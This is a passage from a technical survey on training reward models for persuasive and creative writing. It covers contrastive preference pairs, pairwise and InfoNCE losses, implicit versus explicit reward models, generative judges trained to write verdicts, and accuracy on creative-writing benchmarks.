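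When the team replaced the list of aspects with general words such as "good" and "bad", accuracy fell by 1.6 to 4.3 points. The method therefore relies on the prompt writer knowing what makes an answer good. The team acknowledge this limitation, which is serious for tastes that readers can't put into words.

A language model can also produce the worse answer without being asked to write badly. In *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) had a model write a related but different question and answer it well, which produced competent prose that doesn't answer the original question. The team used 20,582 prompts that called for reasoning, and trained a generative reward model in rounds. In each round, the current model wrote 15 judgments of each pair. The team kept one whose verdict matched the built-in label, discarded the pair if none did, and trained the next model on the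 remaining pairs and their chosen judgments.

Llama 3 70B rose from 75.4% to 88.3% on RewardBench after five rounds of training without any human labels. The same procedure with human-labelled pairs peaked at 87.0%. A separate comparison tested two ways of producing the worse answer in each pair. Asking directly for a bad answer gave 80.7%, while answering a different question gave 83.8%. Asking for a bad answer may do worse because the result is bad in several obvious ways, so the model can identify it without checking whether it answers the question.

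The gain was much smaller on a test of human preferences between chatbot answers, where agreement rose from 77.8% to 78.9%. The trick is also hard to adapt to persuasiveness. Using a good essay in favour of a bus line as the bad answer to the tram prompt would train a reward model to check the topic, which has little to do with persuasion.

### Pairs from a larger and a smaller model

The prompt can stay the same if different models write the two answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) had two small Qwen 2.5 models answer the same prompts, and always labeled the three-billion-parameter model's answer as better than the 1.5-billion-parameter model's. They then trained a policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model.

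The trained eight-billion-parameter model averaged 63.4 on 11 benchmarks, up from 57.2. Training the same model on pairs from much larger models, with about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o labels, had brought it to 63.0. Yet the better of the two small models that generated the new pairs averaged only 57.5. The team hypothesizes that the difference (the "delta") between two answers can improve a model even when neither answer is better than what the model already writes.

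Model size was a fairly good label. GPT-4o chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of the pairs. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compared such labels with known answers and found agreement of 84.5% to 89.1% on agentic tasks, but only about 66% on reasoning. These comparisons with known answers cover only the quarter or less of pairs that the answers could rank. In most of the others, both models were wrong.

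A model can learn from preference pairs to do more of something without learning when to stop. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues took a model that used about six bold section headings per answer and trained it on pairs in which an answer with three headings beat an answer with two. The model then used 81 headings per answer, making nearly every word a heading. When both answers in each pair had three headings, training hardly changed the number.

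In that experiment, the difference was the one the team intended. But two writers usually differ in many ways, and training can pick up any that are consistent. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a single feature can give away when the same two models write every pair:

accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × |p(winner) − p(loser)|

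Here p(winner) is the share of the winning model's answers that have the feature, and p(loser) is the share for the losing model. Suppose the larger model is the winner and uses bullet points in 80% of its answers, while the smaller one uses them in 30%. The rule "prefer bullet points" is right when only the larger model uses them, which happens in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs. It is wrong when only the smaller model uses them, which happens in 6%. In the remaining 38%, both answers or neither have bullet points, so a random guess is right half the time and total accuracy is 56% + 19% = 75%. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the two models still differ just as much in how often they use bullet points.

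The winning answer was longer in 82% of the pairs from two Qwen3 models and in 87% of those from two Gemma 2 models, compared with 55% in a dataset that mixed many writers and used an AI labeller. Pairs from the OLMo 2 family had almost no length bias, but they had other giveaways. A simple classifier trained on formatting features such as bold text, but not length, was tested on answers to maths problems. It scored 83% at separating winners from losers for one pair of models and 100% for another, where guessing would score 50%.

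Curci and colleagues also found that training on pairs from two Qwen3 models made half of the policies worse, while the mixed dataset improved all of them. Pairs from nine writers without an AI labeller improved three of four policies, but by less than the mixed dataset did. This conflicts with the earlier success of delta learning, but the two teams used different prompts, writers and policies, so it is hard to say which result is more typical. Curci and colleagues could not remove the giveaways one by one to prove that they caused the damage. But the giveaways are a plausible cause, and *Olmo 3*, which combined delta-learning pairs with AI-labelled ones, also had to control a bias toward longer answers.

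A pair's label may not describe even the main difference between its two answers. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) trained four versions of a model on pairs of answers to maths problems, one for each combination of right and wrong. All four improved on the starting score of about 71.1%, reaching 71.9% to 73.0%, including the version trained on pairs that consistently preferred the wrong answer to the right one. Correctness was evidently only part of what the model learned.

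*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) tries to keep the styles of the two answers closer together. It starts with two versions of a weak model, one from before preference training and one from after. To write the winning answer, it scores each possible next token by

(1 − α) × log(p_after / p_before) + α × log(p_after)

where p_after and p_before are the probabilities that the two versions give the token. With α = 1, the trained version writes as usual. Smaller values favour tokens that training made more likely, and so exaggerate whatever the training changed. A stronger model first learns to imitate these answers and then writes the losing answers itself. Because of the imitation, the two sets of answers should be similar in style, which serves the same purpose as RLCD's second rule. The length of the winning answers also stayed stable as α changed.

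The method improved both Qwen and Llama models on two tests of general chatbot answers. Using it for persuasiveness would require a weak model that someone had already trained to be persuasive, along with its earlier version. A team that still lacks a good measure of persuasiveness is unlikely to have such a model.

### One claim, two paragraphs

The same arithmetic applies when one model writes from two prompts, since each prompt brings its own habits. Suppose a team gives a strong language model the claim that the town should build a tram line, and asks for a paragraph that argues for it "more persuasively" and another that does so "less persuasively". It might get something like this (the figures are invented):

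> **More persuasive:** The town should build the tram line. The bus across the centre takes 35 minutes, and a tram would take 15. It would carry 9,000 passengers a day and take 3,000 cars off the roads outside our schools. It will pay for itself within 20 years. We can keep sitting in traffic, or we can build a town our children will want to stay in.

> **Less persuasive:** The town should perhaps build the tram line. The bus across the centre can be slow, and a tram might be somewhat faster. Some residents may find it useful, although the cost would be high and the benefits are uncertain.

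The prompts differ by one word, but the paragraphs differ in at least five ways, and each one is enough to identify the winner.

| Difference | More persuasive | Less persuasive | Rule that finds the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 65 words | 40 words | Choose the longer text |
| Confidence | No hedging | "Perhaps", "might", "somewhat", "may" | Choose the text with fewer hedges |
| Facts | Five figures | None | Choose the text with more numbers |
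| Tone | "We" and "our", four times in all | Impersonal | Choose the text with more "we" and "our" |
| Balance | No drawbacks | High cost, uncertain benefits | Choose the text without "although" |

If any of these differences appears in every pair, a reward model that learns only that difference will score 100%, both in training and on new pairs made the same way. Its accuracy could fall to about 50% on essays by people who all write at similar length and with similar confidence. A less consistent difference can also cause trouble. If 90% of the less persuasive paragraphs contain hedges and 20% of the more persuasive ones do, preferring paragraphs without hedges gives 85% accuracy. A team can catch the simplest case, a difference in length, by checking how often the longer text is labelled the winner.

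Real rewrites show similar patterns. In *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024) asked language models to make short texts more or less persuasive while keeping the length similar. The models still tended to write shorter texts when reducing persuasion and slightly longer ones when increasing it. In *Can AI-Generated Persuasion Be Detected?* by Modzelewski, Golik and colleagues (2026), human-written persuasive texts averaged 72 words, AI paraphrases 79, versions rewritten to make the persuasion subtler 81, and versions rewritten for a stronger effect 87. Pairing a human text with an AI rewrite would therefore add a length difference even if the prompt didn't mention persuasion. AI detectors also identified persuasion more easily in the strengthened versions than in the human originals. The team suspect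 that models overdo the obvious signs of persuasion when asked for more of it.

Some of these differences are part of how a text persuades, so removing them all would be a mistake. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment in which telling a model to argue without facts or evidence cut its persuasive effect by more than half. In another, a hesitant style made people trust the model's messages less. If a team held length, facts, confidence and tone fixed, the two tram paragraphs might end up nearly identical. Under the more workable standard in *DynaCF* (2026), a longer winning answer does no harm as long as the reward model still prefers it once the surface difference is gone. By this standard, a reward model may favour a paragraph for its relevant facts, but not simply for containing digits.

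More careful rewriting reduces unintended changes but doesn't eliminate them. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) asks a language model to worsen one attribute of an answer and change as little else as possible, but describes the results as approximations. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typos, whatever attribute they had asked it to change. To measure what existing reward models respond to, they compared a rewritten answer with a second rewrite that reversed the change, so that both texts had corrected typos.

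A team making training pairs could apply this idea by pairing two rewrites instead of an original and a rewrite. But this cancels only the changes that both rewrites share. If the "more persuasive" rewrite adds words and the "less persuasive" one removes them, the two texts will still differ in length.

### The prompt's idea of persuasion

The main weakness of contrastive pairs is that the label records what the prompt asked for, which may not be what a reader experiences. This weakness would remain even if the two texts differed only in the requested quality. A resident who doubts that any tram pays for itself in 20 years may trust the second paragraph more because it states the cost. The label is wrong for that reader, and generating more pairs the same way will repeat the error.

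A stronger generator follows both prompts more faithfully, so the label becomes a more reliable record of the instruction, but the instruction still may not have had the intended effect on readers. That effect can also change over time, which a label fixed by the prompt can't reflect. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI-written messages were longer, more confident and less hedged than human ones, and more persuasive overall. But their advantage shrank as the experiment went on, possibly because participants were getting used to the style.

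It also seems easier to make a text less persuasive than more persuasive, since human raters in the study by Pauli and colleagues agreed more often with the intended change when the text was meant to be less persuasive. Much of the contrast in a pair may therefore come from the weakened text. A reward model trained on such pairs could become very good at recognising deliberately weak writing, which will seldom appear when it compares two essays whose writers were both trying to persuade.

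## Training objectives, from the pairwise loss to written judgments

A training objective is a formula that measures how badly the reward model fits the labelled pairs, and training changes the model to reduce that number. Nearly all scalar reward models use the Bradley–Terry loss or a variation on it. Generative reward models learn from text instead, but their training depends just as much on the labels.

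### The pairwise loss and its gradient

Let d be the reward model's score for the chosen answer (the labelled winner) minus its score for the rejected one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of the label is sigmoid(d), and the probability of all the labels in a dataset is the product of these terms, one per pair. Lambert derives the loss by maximum likelihood, which means finding the model that makes this product as large as possible. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns a quantity to maximize into one to minimize. Each pair then contributes

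loss = −log(sigmoid(d)) = log(1 + e^(−d))

The derivative of the loss, or gradient, gives the strength of the push that a pair exerts on the gap between its two scores:

gradient = −e^(−d) / (1 + e^(−d)) = sigmoid(d) − 1

A negative gradient means that training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other.

| Score gap d | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
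| 2 | 88.1% | 0.127 | −0.119 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | −0.500 |
| −2 | 11.9% | 2.127 | −0.881 |

A pair that the model ranks wrongly by 2 pushes its scores about seven times as hard as one it ranks correctly by 2. The model therefore learns mostly from pairs it ranks wrongly, which is a drawback when some labels are wrong. Suppose the model has correctly learned that tram essay A is better than B by 2, but the AI labeller picked B. The gap for this pair is −2, so the wrong label exerts one of the strongest pushes in the dataset.

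The size of an update also depends on how differently the model represents the two answers. A scalar reward model computes each score from its internal state, a long list of numbers called a representation. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the update to the final scoring layer equals the gradient above times the distance between the two representations. When the representations are nearly the same, their effects almost cancel and the model learns little from the pair, even if it ranked the pair wrongly.

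To correct this, the team gave each pair a weight inversely proportional to that distance. Average accuracy on RewardBench rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points in four comparisons. Nearly all the gain came from reasoning pairs, where two similar answers may differ by a single error. Accuracy on difficult chat pairs changed by about half a point at most. For the tram essays, the finding suggests that obvious contrastive pairs could outweigh subtle ones in a mixed dataset. But the extra weight also amplifies labelling errors on similar essays, where an AI labeller is most likely to be wrong.

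### Several worse answers at once

The pairwise loss is a special case of InfoNCE, a loss that *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018) introduced for training a model to pick out one matching item (the positive) from several others (the negatives). If the positive scores s₀ and the K negatives score s₁ to s_K, then

loss = −log( e^(s₀) / (e^(s₀) + e^(s₁) + … + e^(s_K)) )

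With one negative, dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(s₀) leaves

loss = −log( 1 / (1 + e^(s₁ − s₀)) ) = −log(sigmoid(s₀ − s₁))

This pairwise loss is the Bradley–Terry loss, as Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Self-Supervised Visual Preference Alignment*. They trained a model that answers questions about images, and produced the worse answers by showing the model distorted images. Moderate distortion worked better than very weak or very strong distortion.

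With several negatives, InfoNCE treats the label as a choice of one item from a set. Erol, Evren and colleagues (2026), in *When Softmax Fails at the Top*, connect InfoNCE to the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger sets. They find that the model's assumptions fit poorly when scores have a fixed maximum, which similarity scores have but reward scores don't.

Suppose a reward model scores a persuasive essay about trams at 2 and three worse essays at 1, 0 and −1. It gives the persuasive essay a 64% chance of being the best, so the loss is 0.44. The gradient of the loss with respect to each worse essay's score equals the chance the model gives that essay, which is 24%, 9% and 3%. The highest-scoring of the three accounts for about two-thirds of their total. Splitting the same essays into three pairs would give similar gradients of 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, so including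 the extra essays probably matters more than which of the two losses is used.

A theoretical argument also supports using more negatives. The InfoNCE loss gives a lower bound on the information the positive shares with its context, and that bound can't exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is one bit for a pair and two bits for a set of four. But the bound assumes that the negatives are random samples, and deliberately worsened essays aren't random. *Rethinking InfoNCE* (2021) adds the condition that the labels be fully reliable, which is rarely true of AI-made labels.

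Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested training on several worse answers ("negatives") per prompt in *STAIF*, a method for training models to follow complicated instructions. A language model wrote one answer that followed the whole instruction, then three worse ones from altered instructions that dropped half of the subjective requirements (such as an encouraging tone), dropped all of them, or reversed them. Using three negatives instead of one raised the share of prompts on which the trained model followed every instruction by 3.1 to 4.4 percentage points on two tests. The team trained a policy directly, not a reward model, and ran each experiment once. They also didn't compare the three-negative loss with three ordinary pairs, so the gain could come entirely from the additional answers.

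Using several negatives might still reduce the problem of giveaways in contrastive pairs. If one worse tram essay lacks evidence, another hedges and a third is too long, none of these flaws alone distinguishes the winner from all three. But if the winner is always the most confident of the four, the reward model can still identify it by confidence alone.

InfoNCE can also use ratings. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (2024) describes a version called InfoNCA, which gives each answer a target probability proportional to e^(r/c), where r is the answer's rating and c is a constant. With c = 1, three essays rated 5, 4 and 2 would get targets of about 70.5%, 26% and 3.5%. A larger c makes the targets more equal. InfoNCA suits an AI labeller that rates several answers together, because the second-best essay gets some of the target probability instead of none.

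### Margins, soft labels and label smoothing

Plain labels don't distinguish a strong preference from a near-tie. Adding a margin m changes the loss to −log(sigmoid(d − m)), so the chosen answer must lead by more before the gradient shrinks. A soft label replaces certainty with a probability p, using the formula given earlier for AI labellers' probabilities. Label smoothing applies the same formula to every pair with a fixed p, such as 0.9.

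| Objective | Gradient | Gradient at d = 2 | Gap at which the push stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loss | sigmoid(d) − 1 | −0.12 | Never |
| Margin of 1 | sigmoid(d − 1) − 1 | −0.27 | Never |
| Soft label of 0.6 | sigmoid(d) − 0.6 | +0.28 | 0.41 |
| Smoothing to 0.9 | sigmoid(d) − 0.9 | −0.02 | 2.20 |

A gap of 2 implies a preference stronger than the soft label's 60%, so the gradient is positive and training would narrow the gap.

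Soft labels suit an AI labeller whose probabilities are informative, for example because the team averaged them over both presentation orders or over several labellers. Smoothing is cruder, and suits a team that knows that about one label in ten is wrong but not which ones. It discourages the model from memorizing individual errors, but it can't correct a consistent bias, since it softens right and wrong labels equally. Margins need a trustworthy measure of how much better the winner is, which contrastive prompts don't supply.

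In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) estimated preference strength without collecting more labels. They trained ten reward models on the same human-labelled conversations, shuffled differently each time. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's score from the chosen answer's and averaged this gap across the ten models. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher even after training on the opposite label. When GPT-4 relabelled separate validation pairs, its labels matched the originals on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average gaps, about 54% of those with gaps near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest.

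The team then sorted the training pairs by average gap, split them into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the lowest two tenths did worse than guessing on the validation pairs, and those trained on the next two scored about 50%. Reversing the labels in the lowest two tenths produced much better models. Since the texts and the loss were the same, the labels alone determined whether the model learned the preference or its opposite. The same would hold for any of these objectives, because the label is their only information about which essay is better.

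Reversing labels in this way is risky for matters of taste. Ten models trained on the same data tend to learn the majority's preferences, so a reader with unusual but consistent taste could look like a careless one. GPT-4 may also share some of the models' biases, which would make its agreement less reassuring.

When models were trained on the tenth with the largest gaps, the loss quickly fell to zero, but they had picked up superficial patterns and did worse on other pairs. Soft labels helped, and combining them with margins worked best. Contrastive pairs probably behave similarly, since the two answers are often easy to tell apart. Some smoothing is therefore a sensible default for them, while large margins alone would push the model to give more weight to whatever superficial pattern it has found.

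The evidence on margins and smoothing is mixed. Wang and colleagues concluded that margins based on their estimates almost always help. (Their paper shows the margin outside the sigmoid, presumably a misprint, since it would have no effect on training there.) Xie and colleagues found that using the margins supplied with a dataset lowered average accuracy in three of four comparisons, possibly because those margins were noisy. They also found that smoothing every label lowered accuracy in both comparisons, by 0.9 and 2.3 points. Wang and colleagues smoothed only the labels they suspected were wrong, which may explain why smoothing worked better for them.

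Cleaner labels also made reinforcement learning more stable. Wang and colleagues trained a policy with each reward model, without the usual penalty for diverging from the original model. The policy diverged quickly and erratically late in training when the reward model used the plain loss or margins alone, but steadily when it used reversed or softened labels. GPT-4 judged that all the modified reward models led to clearly better replies to harmful prompts, but the improvement on ordinary requests was smaller.

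### Contrastive losses on representations

Wang and colleagues also added what they call contrastive learning, which uses a contrastive loss to separate representations. This loss works on any answers and has nothing to do with contrastive pairs.

The team's reason for adding it was that chosen and rejected answers had very similar representations, which left the scoring layer little to work with. They tried two existing methods. SimCSE runs each answer through the model twice, randomly switching off different parts of the network each time. It then applies InfoNCE with the two versions of the same answer as the match and other answers as the negatives, comparing similarities instead of reward scores. SwAV groups representations into clusters and trains the model to predict one version's cluster from the other version. The team applied each method both to the answers themselves and to the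 difference between the two answers in a pair. The full objective was

total loss = reward loss + β × contrastive loss

where β sets how much the added part counts.

In a plot of the representations, chosen and rejected answers overlapped less after training with SimCSE. Rewards also rose more steadily during reinforcement learning, and GPT-4 judged the resulting policies slightly better than those trained with the ordinary reward model. SimCSE on the answers themselves gave the best results overall. Xie and colleagues' finding that answers further apart produce larger updates may explain these results.

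This gain was modest and came from one study of early-2024 models, with GPT-4 as the judge. The added loss doesn't use the preference labels, so it can help a reward model distinguish two tram essays but can't help it learn which one is more persuasive.

The same report describes MetaRM, a method for when the policy's answers drift away from the original training pairs and the reward model can no longer distinguish between those answers. MetaRM first adjusts the reward model to spread out its scores for the policy's new answers. It then computes the ordinary loss on the old labelled pairs with the adjusted model, and uses the result to update the original model. This in effect gives more weight to labelled pairs that also help separate the new answers. The team used MetaRM to keep improving the policy for three to four rounds without collecting new labels. The old labels still determine what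 counts as better, so the method assumes that the qualities people preferred in the old answers also matter in the new ones.

### Making new pairs without writing text

A team with few labelled pairs can also create more of them inside the model's representation space. In *Limited Preference Data?*, Tao, Du and Li (2025) did this with a method called LENS. They started with 1,000 labelled pairs and used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to turn each answer into a representation. They then trained a small network called a variational autoencoder to compress each representation into a few numbers (typically 16) and reconstruct it. An extra term in the network's loss pushed the compressed versions of preferred and rejected answers apart.

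To make new examples, the team added a little random noise to a compressed answer and reconstructed a full representation from it. They then paired preferred answers with rejected ones, using original and synthetic examples of both, and trained a small scoring network on all the pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss.

Each reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and a separate, stronger reward model scored the choices. On conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, expanding the dataset eightfold raised the average score from 1.43 to 2.20, compared with 1.93 for the best method that generated and labelled new text. Making the synthetic examples took 0.2 hours instead of 3.6. Adding noise directly to the representations, without the autoencoder, hardly helped.

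Each synthetic pair keeps the label of the original pair, which is safe only if the noise doesn't reverse the preference. Tao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the true score gap of a synthetic pair is at least the original gap minus a term for noise and reconstruction error. The synthetic pair therefore keeps the original order if the original gap is large enough, but might not if the gap is small. In the tram example, the risk of a reversal is greatest for two competent essays that readers find almost equally persuasive.

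Too little noise produced near-copies, and too much produced unrealistic representations. Pushing preferred and rejected answers too far apart also hurt, probably because the synthetic pairs became too easy. The method can't add a kind of persuasion missing from the original 1,000 pairs. It also produces no text, so nobody can read the new examples to check their labels.

### Implicit reward models

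Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy without a separate reward model, uses the same Bradley–Terry loss but computes the score from the policy's own probabilities:

r(answer) = β × log( p_trained(answer) / p_original(answer) )

Here β is a fixed constant, unrelated to the β in the previous formula. An answer gets a high score if training has made the policy more likely to write it. The trained policy can therefore rank answers, which makes it an implicit reward model. A model with a separate scoring layer is called an explicit reward model.

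Explicit and implicit reward models can handle rewording very differently, even when they start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) used prompts that asked whether the model agreed with various statements. They wrote four answers that agreed, which they labelled as preferred, and four that disagreed. Both types of model learned to rank these answers perfectly. On paraphrases of the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

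The cause lies in how each type computes its score. If the rest of the model stays fixed, one training step changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h_new · (h_chosen − h_rejected)

where each h is a representation and the dot measures how closely two of them align. Since representations capture much of an answer's meaning, a paraphrase of the chosen answer should gain too. An implicit model instead raises the probability of the chosen answer's exact words. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to one, so raising "agree" can lower other words that would fit in the same place, including some with the same meaning. Lowering the rejected answer's words can likewise raise paraphrases of the rejected answer.

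On general chatbot answers, explicit models were usually more accurate than implicit ones, both when the test answers resembled the training data and when the team paraphrased them or translated them into French or Spanish. But implicit models did equally well or better on mathematics and code after training on general chat. The team also ruled out a popular explanation, that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. On a puzzle about finding a route through a network, an implicit model recognized correct routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not write a correct one.

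A reward model for persuasiveness will constantly have to score familiar arguments in new words, so an explicit reward model is safer than DPO. A team that uses DPO because it is simpler should test the resulting model on paraphrased essays before using it for ranking.

### Training a model to write its verdict

The simplest way to train a generative reward model is to show it the prompt and both answers and have it output the correct letter. The loss is −log P(correct letter), the usual next-token prediction loss. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) tried this with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and UltraFeedback's AI-labelled pairs. Before this training, the model matched the labels 52.25% of the time when it answered directly and 67.75% when it reasoned first. Training on verdicts alone raised this to around 73–74%, about the same as a scalar model trained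 on the same pairs.

Training the model to reason requires written judgments as well as labels. The loss then has a part for the reasoning and a part for the verdict that follows:

loss = −log P(reasoning) − log P(correct letter, given the reasoning)

A judge can be trained on reasoning written by a stronger model, a practice known as distillation. Mahan and colleagues found that a small model trained entirely on GPT-4's reasoning matched only 62.6% of the UltraFeedback labels, fewer than the untrained judge. They suspect that it had learned a style of argument that it couldn't reproduce reliably on unfamiliar pairs. A model that started with GPT-4's reasoning and then trained for further rounds on its own reasoning reached 71.7%.

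The model can also generate its own reasoning from the start, with a filter that keeps only judgments that match the label, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. Training on these judgments gave a model that matched 67.4% of the labels, no better than the untrained model. One reason may be that a guess between two answers is right half the time, so many poor arguments pass the filter. The team got better results by pairing reasoning that led to the right verdict with reasoning that led to the wrong one, and training on those pairs with DPO. The resulting model matched 73.9% of the labels. It was also the most accurate on RewardBench, which it hadn't trained on, with 81.9% compared with 77.8% for the untrained judge.

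Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) scaled up distillation in *GRAM-R²*. They first trained a model to explain a given label, using about 40,500 examples with written reasoning. This model then wrote explanations for a million labelled pairs that had none. The team sampled several explanations for each pair and ranked them with a formula that scores pair-specific explanations above generic ones. After training on the best explanations, the reward model labelled 1.5 million new pairs over three rounds. The team kept only its confident labels, and the explanation model wrote explanations for them.

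The finished 8-billion-parameter model scored 85.7% on RM-Bench, a test of fine distinctions between answers. A plain generative model trained on the same labelled data scored 79.2%, and a scalar model scored 76.0%. The finished model led the plain generative model by 8.7 points on mathematics but 1.2 on chat. Step-by-step reasoning can expose an error in a calculation, but it may help much less in judging which chat reply is better.

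Reinforcement learning doesn't need example reasoning at all. The model writes several judgments of each pair and earns 1 point for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't. A common algorithm called GRPO, which Hong and colleagues used to train their policy on checkable instructions, compares each result with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

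If six of eight judgments match the label, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each matching judgment gets an advantage of about 0.58, which makes its reasoning more likely, and each of the other two gets about −1.73, which makes its reasoning less likely. If all eight agree, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

The reward depends only on the final letter, so it can favour poor reasoning that happens to reach the labelled answer. This is a particular danger with the tram essays, because a capable model can argue plausibly for either one. If the label wrongly favours the more confident essay, reinforcement learning will reward arguments that praise confidence. The explaining model in *GRAM-R²* would have the same problem, because it has to justify whichever label it receives. The reward model would then learn the error along with a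 convincing explanation for it.

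## How accurate reward models are on creative writing and other matters of taste

Three public benchmarks test reward models on creative writing, each using the judgments of different readers. WritingPreferenceBench, introduced in *Beyond Correctness*, uses labels from trained annotators. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2026) takes its labels from Reddit votes. The Writing Quality benchmark, introduced in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu, 2025), relies mostly on the judgments of expert writers. The table gives the best score for each kind of model. A zero-shot judge is a general language model that gets instructions but no examples or special training.

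| Benchmark | Source | Whose preference | Best scalar reward model | Best generative reward model | Best zero-shot judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WritingPreferenceBench (English) | *Beyond Correctness* | Trained annotators | 62.6% | 81.8% | 68.7% |
| LitBench | Fein and colleagues | Reddit voters | 78% | 78% | 73% |
| Writing Quality | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Expert writers, plus public votes in one of five sets | 73.4% | 70.2% | 64.3% |

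The rows aren't directly comparable because LitBench and the Writing Quality benchmark trained their reward models on labels similar to those in their tests. WritingPreferenceBench tested existing reward models that other teams had built for other purposes.

### Where the pairs and labels come from

WritingPreferenceBench contains only AI-written text. Two creative-writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and Gemini 2.5 Pro expanded the outlines into full prompts. Twenty language models each wrote five answers to every prompt. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the answers for bad grammar, factual errors or ignoring the prompt. Annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3, where 3 means creative enough to publish, 2 means competent but predictable, and 1 means formulaic.

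A pair entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which answer was better, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths were not too far apart. The agreement rule is weak because two of three people will always agree on a winner unless someone gives a tie. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. In English, the median score was 3 for the preferred answers and 2 for the others, so a typical pair compares creative writing with competent writing. Only four people annotated the English texts, after eight hours of training that included 50 shared practice examples, so their labels reflect a small group's shared idea of creativity.

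LitBench contains only human-written stories, from a forum where users answer the same prompt and vote on one another's work. Raw votes are a poor measure of preference, so LitBench kept only pairs in which both stories had at least 10 votes, the vote counts differed by at least 25%, and the winner was posted later. The last condition was needed because an older story has had more time to collect votes. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so LitBench removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 2,480 test pairs of stories from 2023 onwards and 43,827 training pairs of older ones.

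Votes still depend on humour, timing and the author's reputation, as Fein and colleagues acknowledge. To see what else the labels reflect, they trained a simple model on 32 features that differed between winning and losing stories, and it correctly predicted 61.2% of held-out labels. Characters' inner thoughts and witty dialogue counted in a story's favour, while long passages of world-building counted against it.

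The Writing Quality benchmark combines five existing datasets with 4,729 pairs in total. Expert writers supplied the labels for four of them:

- Synthetic Mirror has 1,120 pairs of a human text and an AI text.
- LAMP has 1,206 pairs drawn from AI drafts and edited versions of them.
- Style Mimic has 300 pairs of human texts, in which a creative-writing student imitates an award-winning author.
- Art or Artifice has 144 pairs of longer texts, some by people and some by AI.

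The fifth has 1,959 pairs of AI answers with votes by users of Chatbot Arena.

### Judges without special training

On WritingPreferenceBench, 14 zero-shot judges averaged 53.9% across the benchmark's two languages. Reasoning at length didn't consistently help. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while the best judge, ByteDance's Doubao-1.5-Pro, is not a reasoning model. Judges did much better on LitBench, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 73% and several other large models scored 70% or 71%.

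The prompts may explain part of the difference. Fein and colleagues wrote several for their judges and, for each model family, kept the one that worked best on 500 validation pairs. Two or three of these prompts told the judge to predict which story would get more votes on Reddit. The judges on WritingPreferenceBench all got the same prompt, which asked about creativity, style and emotional resonance but didn't describe the readers whose choices the judges had to match.

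Another reason may be that LitBench has no AI-written text. On the Writing Quality benchmark, GPT-4o scored 40.9%, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Most of the shortfall came from Synthetic Mirror, where it agreed with the experts on only 7.5% of pairs. A score that far below chance means GPT-4o could distinguish the texts very well but nearly always preferred the AI text. Using it to label pairs like these would produce very consistent training labels for almost the opposite of the experts' taste.

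The newer o3 scored 67.7% on Synthetic Mirror and 64.3% overall, but only 41.4% on LAMP. Pangram, a tool for detecting AI text, beat every zero-shot judge, scoring 65.0% overall. The team counted the less AI-like text in each pair as Pangram's choice. Pangram was right on every pair in Synthetic Mirror but close to chance on Style Mimic and the Chatbot Arena pairs, so its high average is weak evidence of literary judgment.

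The same caution applies to Skywork-Reward-8B, an existing scalar reward model that scores 93% on RewardBench. It scored 60.5% overall on the Writing Quality benchmark, but that includes 90.3% on Synthetic Mirror, one of the benchmark's five sets. It averaged 53% on the other four.

These judges date from 2024 and 2025. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 263 WritingPreferenceBench pairs in English and Chinese. The pairs are part of LongJudgeBench, the paper's benchmark for judges of long texts. Each judge evaluated every pair in both orders, and its accuracy is the average across the two orders. In a second run, the judges also received a rubric, a written list of criteria.

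| Judge | Accuracy | Accuracy with a rubric | Pairs where the verdict changed with the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 63.9% | 63.7% | 21.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 61.6% | 60.7% | 16.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 59.1% | 57.8% | 17.9% |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.8% | 58.6% | 43.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 58.4% | 58.4% | 62.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 55.9% | 55.7% | 10.6% |
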